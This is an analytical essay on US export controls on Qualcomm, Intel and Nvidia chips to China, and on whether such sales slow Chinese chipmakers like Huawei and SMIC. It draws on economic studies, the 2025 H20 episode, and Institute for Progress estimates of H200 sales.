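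For most of this period, Qualcomm also took no sales from a comparable Chinese processor, because no one in China could yet make one in quantity. Once SMIC could make the new Kirin, Huawei put it in its flagship phone, although Qualcomm's licence was still in force. Qualcomm did not expect material sales to Huawei after that, yet all of the $560 million came afterwards. Huawei was evidently using both chips, either because SMIC could not make enough Kirins or because phones already on sale used Qualcomm's.

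The imports may even have helped China's drive for self-sufficiency. Analysts in late 2020 thought Huawei's stock of chips could run out within months and cripple its phone business. Qualcomm's processors kept Huawei's brand and shops in the market for two and a half years, so Huawei still had a large phone business when its new Kirin chip was ready. Without those processors, Huawei might have released a weaker Chinese chip sooner or left the high end of the market. I know of no evidence that settles which.

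Huawei had unusually strong reasons to keep developing its own processors. The licence didn't let it buy Qualcomm chips with 5G, which buyers of expensive phones in China increasingly expected, whereas its own processor could support 5G. Huawei also owned the team that designed its Kirin processors, and each Kirin it used kept money in the company that would otherwise have gone to Qualcomm. Neither reason applies to ByteDance when it chooses between Nvidia and Huawei, since Nvidia's H200 is better than Huawei's Ascend chips and ByteDance earns nothing from Ascend's success.

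Laptops are a better test of how foreign sales affect Huawei, because Intel's licence was not limited to old products. In April 2024 Huawei launched a laptop with Intel's newest Core Ultra 9 processor, according to TechNode's *US revokes licenses for chip shipments to Huawei, impacting Intel and Qualcomm* (2024). Within days of the US revoking the licence, an alleged internal letter circulated that urged staff to release computers with Huawei's own Kirin X processors by the end of the year. Huawei staff said they had received no such letter, according to TechNode's *Huawei's PC chipset contingency plan does not exist, Huawei staff say* (2024). But in 2025 Huawei began selling laptops with a Kirin X90 processor.

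Huawei used American processors in its mainstream laptops while it could buy good ones, and switched to its own soon after it lost access to them. That fits the claim that sales hold back domestic chips. But the timing suggests that the design was well under way before the revocation, because a year is too short to develop a laptop processor from nothing. Intel's sales may therefore have delayed the chip's use more than its development. Such a delay still matters, since an unused chip brings in no revenue and no customer feedback for its designers.

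### Studies of other restricted companies

Economists have looked for similar responses across many Chinese companies that lost access to American goods. The largest effects followed a 2007 American rule, predating the present dispute, that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used similar goods that narrowly escaped the rule as a basis for comparison. Companies affected by the rule sharply reduced their imports of the restricted goods. Their research spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patenting by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Patents rose by 65.1 percent in technologies related to the restricted goods and by 41.6 percent on other subjects.

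Results for the Entity List are less consistent. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* used the different dates on which Washington added companies to the list to compare changes at affected, publicly traded Chinese manufacturers with changes at others. Research intensity, or research spending relative to a company's size, rose by 16.58 percent in the following year. Government subsidies were one reason, and the effect was stronger in state-owned companies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, paired companies on the list with similar ones that were not, using data from 2015 to 2022, and found no increase in research spending or research intensity.

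Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) found in *Technological Decoupling* that Chinese companies under American sanctions produced fewer and lower-quality patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. The effect was smaller for companies that already had many patents.

| Study | Restriction | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on particular goods | Research spending | +49.1% |
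| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on particular goods | Patents | +41.3% |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Entity List | Research intensity | +16.58% in the next year |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Research spending and intensity | No increase |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Number and quality of patents | Decrease |

The disagreement arises partly because the restrictions differ. A company that loses one imported component knows what it has to replace, but the Entity List does broader damage because it can cut a company off from its American research partners as well as its parts. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, found that the effect also changes over time. In their data on listed companies from 2010 to 2017, export controls reduced innovation at first, partly by lowering the quality of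 imported inputs, but led companies to spend more on research in the long run.

Two studies of the Entity List may have reached different results on research spending because of their choice of comparison group. If unlisted companies also increased their research because they feared being listed next, comparing listed companies with them would understate the effect of listing. Huawei's case could well have caused such fear across a whole industry. The subsidies also complicate the comparison, because some of the extra spending reflects Beijing's reaction rather than a decision by the company's managers.

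Patents are a particularly poor measure of self-sufficiency in chips. A patent does not show that a factory can make the product reliably or at a reasonable cost. Much of what SMIC had to learn to produce the new Kirin was practical manufacturing knowledge, which companies often prefer to keep secret rather than patent. Han, Jiang and Mei found that technological separation between the United States and China leads to more patents but not higher profits. Columbia Business School reports that it also reduces the efficiency and market value of Chinese companies, and suggests that they are paying to reinvent what they used to buy. More patents could therefore mean that China is catching up, or that its engineers are duplicating work foreign engineers have already done.

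The studies also measure what happens when companies lose access, while the argument over Hopper chips is about restoring some of it. Restoring access would not necessarily reverse the effects of losing it. A company that hired more inventors and found a Chinese supplier after a ban may well keep both when imports resume, as Huawei kept its processor team.

### Would other buyers behave like Huawei?

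Huawei had already lost its American suppliers, then TSMC, by the time Qualcomm received a licence to sell it chips. Huawei's managers knew from experience that Washington could suddenly end those sales, as it did in 2024. A company without that history might have been much more comfortable relying on Qualcomm.

Other Chinese phone makers offer a partial comparison, because they could buy Qualcomm's 5G processors throughout. They bought enough to account for a significant part of Qualcomm's revenue. In its 2024 filing, Qualcomm warns investors that some Chinese customers have developed their own chips, partly under government pressure and partly for fear of losing access. That fear therefore spread to companies Washington had not restricted, but it did not always keep them designing their own chips. In May 2023 the phone maker Oppo closed its chip design subsidiary, Zeku, and blamed a weak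 economy and phone market. Oppo could give up on its own processors because it had good foreign ones. Three months later Huawei, which could not buy foreign 5G processors, released the Mate 60 Pro.

The effects of the 2007 rule support the same conclusion. Most of the companies it affected had probably never faced a comparable cut-off, and they increased research spending by about half when they lost the imported goods. Evidently, they could have done more research while those goods were on sale. For companies with no experience of a ban, there is reasonable evidence that foreign supply weakens the effort to replace it.

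The Chinese companies that would buy Hopper chips fall somewhere between Oppo and Huawei. The US government has restricted their access to AI chips since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly, so they have good reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. But most of them have never lost a supplier as important as TSMC was to Huawei, and some have no chip business of their own to protect. Huawei's history suggests that they would keep a Chinese supplier even if Nvidia's chips became available. It is much weaker evidence of how many Ascend chips they would buy, because Huawei never had to choose between its own 5G phone processor and a better American one.

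## The H20: selling a weaker chip to keep Chinese buyers dependent, 2025

From 2024, Chinese AI companies could choose between Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's weakened H20. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, then allowed it again, hoping to keep Chinese developers away from Huawei. Within weeks Beijing was telling Chinese companies not to buy the H20.

### Chips made only for China

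In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send China the A100 and H100, its best AI chips, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The export limits published that October covered chips that combined high processing power with very fast links to other chips. Those links matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia slowed the links, kept most of the processing power and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the US government based the limits on processing power instead, both in total and per unit of chip area, so that they covered the A800 and H800 too.

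Nvidia's next attempt was the H20, which reached Chinese buyers in early 2024. It had about a seventh of the H100's processing power but a fifth more high-bandwidth memory, which the 2023 limits did not restrict. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, made this comparison in August 2025 on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY POD*. The table also includes Huawei's best chip at the time, with its processing power calculated from IFP's comparison with the H200.

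| Chip | Processing power (H100 = 100) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 14 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 76 | 3.2 |

On paper, Huawei's chip had about five times the H20's processing power, and the H20 was a poor choice for training a large model. It was much better at inference, which depends more on memory bandwidth. Heim pointed out that the H20 had become more useful since its launch because newer AI models generate long chains of reasoning text before they answer. Developers can also train the next model on that text, so a chip built for inference still helps with training. Huawei could not easily catch up on memory because the United States had banned sales of HBM to China in December 2024.

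Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024, according to Maginative's *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*. Huawei, meanwhile, was delivering its Ascend 910B too slowly for ByteDance, according to a Reuters source cited by Meyer (2024) in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*.

### The block, the reversal and Beijing's refusal

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Such letters let officials stop sales quickly, without first writing a rule. The official reason was a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Mobile World Live. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the letter and had expected to sell about $8 billion in the following quarter, its finance chief said on NVIDIA's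 *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate after trade talks in London that the United States would not exchange chips for rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates and that American industry needs for magnets. In July, however, officials said for the first time that they had always meant to use the block on H20 sales as leverage in trade negotiations, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that they had lifted it in return for magnets, according to Rhodium Group. This made the H20 a riskier purchase for Chinese companies, because Washington could block sales again in the next trade dispute.

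Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences. On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its American rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips. He said he had first asked Huang for 20 percent. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, quotes both the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China objecting to the deal. The government never published a regulation to put the payment into law.

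Beijing began to push back about a week after Nvidia's announcement, when the Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign chips. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over fears that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or back doors. On 10 August an account linked to state television called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe".

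The instructions to buyers were mostly informal. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, citing the Financial Times, says the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other large companies to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review. It also says the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, asked technology companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?* reports that in the same month Beijing ordered publicly owned data centres to get at least half their chips from Chinese makers.

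In July, Nvidia had announced another chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, which it designed for workstations but which companies can also use for AI. Several had said they would order tens of thousands. In mid-September, China's internet regulator told these companies to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times first reported that the order covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then withdrew the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). A few days before the order, Chinese officials had found that Nvidia broke antitrust law by failing to keep promises it made when it bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020. Huang told reporters he was "disappointed", according to Gordon (2025),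 in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*.

Almost no one in China bought the H20 after Washington allowed it again. Fortune (2025) reported no sales to China in the quarter that ended in July, and TrendForce puts sales in the next quarter at $50 million. Nvidia says the August licences brought in about $60 million in total, roughly what it had earned from the H20 every day early in the year. Some of the earlier buyers may have been stockpiling because they expected a ban, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. In 2026 Nvidia issued a sales forecast that assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres.

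Beijing's instructions were probably the main cause of the missing orders, but there may have been others. Nvidia's finance chief blamed both geopolitics and growing competition. Chinese buyers also had a reason to wait, because Trump had said in August that he might allow sales of a weakened version of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

### The argument for dependence

Lutnick made the argument on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chip but would stay one step ahead of what China could build, so that Chinese companies would keep buying. Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*, quotes him as wanting to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them. In the same interview he said that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own". He was therefore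 relying mostly on the learning effect, which leaves Huawei with fewer skilled users.

David Sacks was more concerned with Huawei's sales. In October 2025 he said that Huawei would like China to ban all American chips, so that it could dominate the home market and then use its size to dominate the world market. According to The Daily Wire's *Trump Admin Faces Critical AI Decision*, he thought the United States should consider taking market share from Huawei "with a less current chip" if it could. He also had a trade reason for considering such sales. China had recently cut off rare earths, and he argued that Washington would have to offer something in return as long as it needed Chinese goods.

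Huang had been making a similar case for months. In May 2025 he told investors that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad", and that export restrictions had spurred China's innovation. He argued that half the world's AI researchers were in China, so whichever company won over Chinese developers would be well placed everywhere else. He may be right, but Nvidia expected the Chinese market for AI chips to grow to nearly $50 billion, and his large financial interest in the argument is a good reason to look for independent evidence.

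Huang also says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen from 95 to 50 percent. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that Nvidia has never published the numbers behind this claim, and that the restrictions may have shrunk the market. If so, Chinese makers could have gained much of their market share without selling many more chips.

The argument's supporters disagreed about how good the H20 was. Trump called it "obsolete" and said that Huawei already had a chip that did the same thing. If he was right, the United States was not one step ahead, and Chinese companies had little reason to buy from Nvidia unless they wanted its software or Huawei couldn't deliver enough chips. Huawei's chip had much more processing power, which supported Trump's view, but the H20 had 25 percent more memory bandwidth, which supported Lutnick's.

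Huang described Nvidia's role differently from the administration. In July he told an audience in Beijing that "there's no stopping the pace of domestic innovation", that Nvidia could make a great contribution, and that when one layer of AI technology lags, engineers working on the others make up for it. The administration was allowing the sales in order to slow the development of China's part of that technology. Huang may have been flattering his customers, but if he meant what he said, H20 sales would help Chinese AI companies without doing much to stop Chinese chipmakers from improving.

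Heim doubted that H20 sales would hold Huawei back much. Lutnick had said that Huawei could make only about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while analysts expected Nvidia to sell a million H20s. On those numbers, at least four fifths of the H20s would have added to China's chip supply, even if the rest had replaced every Ascend. H20s could have replaced more Ascends if Huawei was able to make more. Rhodium Group cites estimates of 700,000 or more, which include chips that TSMC had unknowingly made for Huawei through front companies.

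Heim also expected SMIC to keep improving whether or not it had orders for AI chips, since Huawei's phones also rely on SMIC's most advanced production. He compared Nvidia to Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD. He accepted that Huawei's software gets worse when fewer people use it. But Chinese companies were already buying Ascends as insurance against another American ban, so Huawei would still have had customers if the H20 had sold well. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, suggested that companies might buy Ascends and then "put them in the closet", which would teach Huawei very little.

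### Two ways to choose which chips to sell

The Biden administration had tried to hold China's access to American chips at a fixed level while the United States moved ahead, an approach Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place". Chinese chips eventually improve past that limit, and Nvidia then has nothing competitive it can legally sell. A sliding scale would avoid this by raising the limit as Huawei improved, but it would also give Beijing the extra reason Rhodium described to support its chipmakers.

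A sliding scale would depend on Washington keeping its controls on chipmaking tools. If SMIC could buy the best tools, Huawei could make better chips in larger numbers, and the United States would have to offer ever more advanced chips to stay ahead. Rhodium expected toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron to borrow Nvidia's argument and say that controls on their machines only help Chinese rivals. But Nvidia would want the tool controls to stay, because they hold back its main competitor in China.

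John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, proposed a more precise rule, a "rolling technical threshold", in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell China only chips that were at most marginally better than the best China could make at commercial scale. Officials would set the limit using an annual intelligence assessment and four measurements: total processing power, processing power per unit of chip area, the speed of links to other chips, and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar objected to basing the limit on American technology, as Lutnick's "fourth best" did, because American chips were improving so fast that even an older one could put China far ahead of where it would otherwise be.

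In the letter, Moolenaar also proposed capping China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's, counting both imported and Chinese-made chips. The cap is aimed at Chinese AI companies, but it could undermine the plan to keep them dependent, because the more chips China made, the fewer it could import. Moolenaar wrote that American companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips that year. If the cap applied to a single year's chips and every chip counted the same, China could have 1.4 million. It could import 1.2 million American chips if Huawei made 200,000 Ascends, but only 700,000 if Huawei made 700,000.

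Under such a limit, each extra Chinese chip would replace an American one, the reverse of what Sacks wanted. If Chinese production alone reached the limit, Washington would have to stop the sales and leave the market to Huawei. Moolenaar expected tool controls to prevent this by keeping Chinese output small. But the less China produces, the fewer sales Huawei can lose to imported chips, and the less those imports can hold it back.

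A Chinese company that buys from Nvidia risks losing its supplier, as H20 buyers did in April, and a slightly better chip may not be worth that risk. A much better chip might be, but it would also do much more for Chinese AI, which the threshold was supposed to prevent.

Moolenaar wanted to apply the same threshold to chips that Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers. Heim said he would rather rent China the chips than sell them, because the provider has more control over who uses them and can end access later. Renting would also keep Chinese developers on American technology. But for Beijing, rented chips are even less dependable than imported ones, which stay in China when sales stop.

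### Did Lutnick defeat his own policy?

The Financial Times reported in August that some of China's senior leaders found Lutnick's remarks "insulting" and looked for ways to restrict H20 purchases. Many other outlets repeated the story, including Il Sole 24 Ore in *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements*, but all of them relied on the Financial Times report. *The Lutnick Insult*, an ARPU newsletter, quotes a passage from it that attributes the claim to two people with knowledge of the regulators' decisions. They may well have been right, but the account also suits Beijing, because it makes a policy of favouring Chinese chips look like a reaction to American rudeness.

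ARPU argues that Chinese companies and officials had always known the H20 was inferior and could accept that quietly, until an American cabinet member boasted about it on television. In July, before the Financial Times story, Rhodium Group had predicted that talk of getting China "addicted" would only help the security hardliners in Beijing who wanted more self-reliance.

Lutnick spoke only one day after Nvidia announced that sales would resume, so anything Beijing did in late July could have been a response to his words or to the prospect of a million more American chips.

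Beijing had been discouraging H20 purchases before Lutnick took office. According to Meyer, Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the chip. Shares in the AI chip designer Cambricon and in SMIC rose by 20 percent on the next trading day, the most the Shanghai exchange allowed, though this is weak evidence that the guidance mattered, because Chinese shares in general were soaring after a government stimulus. The planning agency also introduced energy rules in 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations, because they called for 0.5 teraflops of processing power per watt and the H20 delivered only 0.37.

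China's requests in the trade talks also suggest that it cared more about making its own chips than buying American ones. According to press reports discussed on ChinaTalk, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Huawei needs for its Ascend chips. Heim said that in their place he would have prioritized HBM over the H20, because it would help China build better chips.

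The earlier guidance and energy rules did little to stop purchases, however. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s in 2024 and were still buying heavily until the American block. In August 2025 Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, predicted that private companies would ignore the new guidance too, because they needed the chips to develop their AI. His prediction was reasonable given the earlier purchases, but it was wrong. Even if Beijing was always going to restrict purchases, that would not explain why its instructions worked in August 2025 after failing a year earlier.

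One likely reason is that the instructions were stronger. The 2024 guidance discouraged purchases, but in 2025 the internet regulator told particular companies to stop and could fine them heavily if they refused. Washington's conduct probably also contributed. After the April block, relying on the H20 was obviously risky. American officials and members of Congress had also begun to discuss putting location tracking in exported chips, which gave Chinese regulators a real security concern to cite, even if they had other motives.

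Chinese chips had also improved. Before the September order, regulators asked domestic chipmakers about their products and concluded that these matched or beat the Nvidia chips China was allowed to buy. The chipmakers had an interest in saying so, and the table above shows that the H20 had more memory bandwidth. But the domestic chips were close enough for Beijing to think it could do without the weaker American ones. Huang was partly right, because each round of American restrictions had left Nvidia with a less attractive product, which was easier for Beijing to refuse.

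Miller suggested that Beijing might also be pressing Nvidia to lobby Washington for better terms. If so, China would have been rejecting the H20 partly to get something better, and its treatment of the more powerful H200 would be a better guide to what it wanted. Schneider thought that Chinese ministries were probably having the same argument among themselves as officials in Washington, with some worried about security and others about Huawei's sales.

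Lutnick's remarks therefore probably made Beijing's response quicker and harsher, but they do not seem to have been its main cause. Chinese leaders had already been warning about dependence on foreign technology for years. Washington also could not easily have hidden its aim. Moolenaar's letter, published six weeks after Lutnick's interview, called for keeping China dependent on American hardware, and the rule he proposed would have required officials to set a new limit each year just above what China could make itself.

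## The 2025 estimate that Hopper sales would add to China's own output

Lennart Heim had expected most H20s to add to China's chip supply, because Huawei made so few Ascends. Saif Khan, Tao Burga, Tim Fist and Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress applied similar reasoning to the much more powerful H200. They published their report on 7 December 2025, the day before news broke that Washington would allow H200 sales. They wrote mostly about how far the sales would shrink America's lead in computing power, but in a few paragraphs on self-sufficiency they explained step by step why the sales might not hold Chinese chipmakers back.

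IFP argues that China cannot make enough AI chips to meet its own demand, so a company that buys an H200 does not leave a Huawei Ascend chip unsold. It also says Beijing will keep protecting Huawei's orders by telling some buyers to use Chinese chips and by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Chinese chipmakers are meanwhile expanding with the help of subsidies. IFP concludes that the sales would probably do little to deter China from pursuing self-sufficiency.

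Scarcity alone does not establish that conclusion. Whether Huawei loses a sale in 2026 depends on how many chips it can make that year, but China's effort and progress toward self-sufficiency depend on what its companies and officials invest over the following years. China could be severely short of chips in 2026, import them, and still have fewer chip factories in 2029 than it would have had without them.

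### How many chips China could make

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated China's output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of America's in 2025 and 1 to 2 percent in 2026. The estimate first appeared in October 2025, in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* The American figure counts chips that American companies design, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. To compare chips of different power, IFP converted them all into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best chip at the time. It projected that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000.

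The two ends of Huawei's range come from forecasters who disagreed about whether its output would rise or fall. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to fall by more than half, from 146,000 in 2025 to 62,000 in 2026, while Bloomberg expected it to rise from 95,000 to 160,000. The range also leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which the brokerage Bernstein thought produced half as much as Huawei. Including them, China's share for 2026 would be about 1.3 to 3.5 percent.

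Other estimates are close to this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, later put Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia accounts for a little under two thirds of American production, so Huawei's output would be about 2.5 percent of the American total.

The White House seems to have believed a much higher figure. A letter from Moolenaar to Lutnick dated 12 December (House Select Committee on China, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that officials making the H200 decision took account of estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. The Institute for Progress's range works out at roughly 310,000 to 800,000. If the White House was right, Huawei had many more sales to lose, and trying to take them away made more sense.

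Nvidia had also given the government high figures, in a report that The Wire China obtained. The company warned that "Huawei production and sales will soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China. It estimated that SMIC would have made more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026 and would be making several million of the older 910B by 2027. Nvidia did no modelling of its own for the report and relied on outside estimates, including some from SemiAnalysis, which IFP also used to argue the opposite.

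SemiAnalysis could supply both sides because it forecast two different things. IFP cites its forecast that SMIC's output of processor dies for Ascends would rise about 2.75-fold between the first and last quarters of 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei has to combine it with memory before it has a chip to sell. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the SemiAnalysis report behind the forecast, expected finished Ascends to fall from 805,000 in 2025 to no more than about 300,000 in 2026, because Huawei would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory. With enough memory, they thought, it could make more than 5 million. The 2.75-fold rise is therefore a sign of how hard SMIC was working, but a poor guide to how many chips Huawei would have to sell. (By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei avoided part of the shortage by fitting slower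 memory to about half its 2026 chips.)

Many of the Ascend chips on sale in 2025 also contained foreign parts. When engineers took 910Cs apart, they found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The Institute for Progress thought China might not yet have manufactured Ascends in volume. Losing an order to Nvidia in 2025 would have cost Huawei money, but might just have left some of its foreign parts in the warehouse. SMIC and China's memory makers would have lost much less than Huawei.

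### When an import displaces a domestic chip

Chinese companies had good reasons to prefer the H200, which had about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei did not plan to match it before the last quarter of 2027. IFP put the H200's lead per dollar at only about 16 percent for processing power and 32 percent for bandwidth, though faults in Huawei's software widened it in practice. When buyers can choose between an imported chip and a domestic one, a better import is more likely to replace the domestic chip. The H200's lead therefore supports the administration's argument, unless Huawei has no chips to spare or Beijing protects Huawei's orders.

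A simple formula shows how these conditions fit together. K is the number of chips that domestic makers can produce in a year, D is total demand, F is the number of foreign chips that buyers can get, and M is the number of domestic chips that the government makes them buy. Suppose that buyers take foreign chips first and turn to domestic ones for the rest. Then:

**Domestic sales = min(K, max(M, D − F))**

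D − F is the demand left after buyers have their foreign chips. Domestic makers sell that many chips or the mandated number, whichever is larger, up to the number they make. The table uses invented round numbers, with K at 100 and D at 250.

| Foreign chips (F) | Mandate (M) | Demand left over (D − F) | Domestic sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
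| 200 | 80 | 50 | 80 |

If buyers import 100 foreign chips, domestic makers still sell all 100 of theirs, because buyers want 150 more. At 200 foreign chips, domestic sales fall to 50. Once imports pass D − K, here 150, each further import reduces domestic sales by one. A mandate to buy 80 domestic chips would raise domestic sales from 50 to 80. But buyers would then have 280 chips and a use for only 250, so they would have to import 30 fewer or leave 30 idle. Miller's suggestion that companies might buy Ascends and put them in the closet describes the second outcome.

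In these terms, IFP claims first that Washington would never sell China enough H200s to reach the turning point, and second that even if it did, Beijing would set M high enough to protect Huawei. If either claim is right, Huawei's sales in a given year would be safe.

Later figures allow a rough test of the first claim. In March 2026, the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* estimated that the new American rule could allow up to a million H200s into China. A million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year, so K is about 250,000 H200 equivalents. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January. If total demand was 2 million, China could import 1.75 million before domestic makers lost a sale, far more than the rule allowed.

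Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, equivalent to about 880,000 H200s in processing power, makes the margin much thinner. The turning point falls to 1.12 million, just above the million that Washington might allow. Demand was probably higher than 2 million, because the same companies were also ordering Chinese chips, although buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. The scarcity claim holds for sales on the scale of the 2026 rule, but for unlimited sales it depends on guesses about demand that no one can check.

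The formula also treats every foreign chip alike, including those that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. Some legal H200s would only replace these. Phillips-Robins expected many of the H200s to do this if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands. These replacements would neither take orders from Huawei nor add much to China's computing power.

In one of its October scenarios, the Institute for Progress (IFP) assumed that China would smuggle about 276,000 B300 equivalents in 2026, compared with 167,000 from all Chinese chipmakers. This assumption weakens IFP's claim that Hopper sales would give China computing power "it has no other way to acquire". It also implies that Chinese chipmakers were already competing with a large illegal supply of Nvidia chips.

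### Two answers on the American lead

IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. The report gives different figures for how much of that lead would remain if Washington allowed unlimited H200 sales to China.

| Where in the report | Use of FP4 | American lead after unrestricted H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
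| Summary | Varies | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| Body | Not at scale | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| Body | At scale | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

FP4 is a four-bit number format. Blackwell chips can calculate in it directly and Hopper chips cannot, so American companies gain more from their newer chips if they learn to use it widely. The summary of IFP's report combines the cases with and without wide use of FP4 into one range, but its lowest figure is 1.2 and the body's is 1.3. The body also says that both the range of 1.3 to 4.0 and the higher range assume wide use of FP4. The statement about the lower range is almost certainly missing a "not", and the table corrects for this. The web version of the report contains the same discrepancies. Five days after the report was published, Phillips-Robins cited IFP for another range, 1.2 to 5 times, which he described as the lead in all installed computing power, not just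 in what companies would add in 2026.

The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 hardly matters. A bigger limitation for the question of self-sufficiency is the assumption that Chinese chipmakers produce the same amount however many chips China imports. The Institute for Progress used 167,000 B300 equivalents for Chinese output in every October scenario, and none of the changes it lists for December affects that approach. The model therefore always adds imports to Chinese output, so its results are not evidence that imports would add to it in reality.

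The starting American lead of 21 to 49 times is also a high estimate, because it assumes no smuggling. In the October version, accounting for smuggling reduced the lead from 31 times to less than 12, even without any legal US chip sales to China.

### What imports could do to next year's factories

The formula takes domestic capacity, K, as given, but domestic makers decide how much to expand it. Next year's K is this year's plus the new capacity they bring into use, which depends on the orders they expect, the profits they can reinvest and the subsidies they receive. Imports can reduce expected orders and profits even in a year when they displace no domestic output.

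In the invented example, 100 imported chips left domestic sales unchanged. But if domestic makers expect 100 imports every year, they can count on at most 150 orders a year and, without a mandate or subsidy, have no commercial reason to build capacity for more. With no imports, they could have planned for 250 and supplied the whole market. The revenue effect can therefore take the form of factories that companies never build, which would not show up in that year's sales figures.

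Profits could fall as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each domestic chip costs 6 to make and sells for 10 during a severe shortage, but for 9 once imports have eased it. A maker that still sells 100 chips earns a profit of 300 instead of 400, so it has a quarter less to spend on research and factories.

Even this year's K depends partly on profits. Patel and colleagues reported that SMIC gave Ascends only a small share of its advanced capacity because phone processors made more business sense. If Ascends sold for less, SMIC would have more reason to favor phone processors, though officials may overrule it. In his letter, Moolenaar mentions a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority.

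The effect on investment depends heavily on whether companies expect the imports to continue. The American rule of January 2026 limited total H200 exports to half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and the Institute for Progress did not expect that limit to grow much, because American buyers were moving to newer chips. A million H200s at the reported price of $27,000 each would be a one-time purchase of $27 billion. Morgan Stanley thought China's domestic AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A company planning to open a factory in 2028 would not give up on a market of that size because of a single batch of older chips, but it might if Washington promised continued sales of chips slightly better than Huawei's best, which Moolenaar's threshold would have allowed.

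The H200 may also never displace Huawei's Ascend chips, because buyers would have to prefer it at a time when Huawei could make more chips than it could sell. Huawei expected to match the H200 at the end of 2027. If it does, and the shortage of Chinese chips lasts until then, the H200 will lose its advantage before Huawei has unsold chips.

Subsidies are the other reason to expect a small effect. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. In December 2025, Beijing was considering a subsidy package worth up to $70 billion. Although the package was for the whole chip industry, it could have covered a large loss of Huawei's sales. Subsidies are less able to replace orders as a guide to what companies should make, because an official can fund a production line without knowing whether customers will want its chips.

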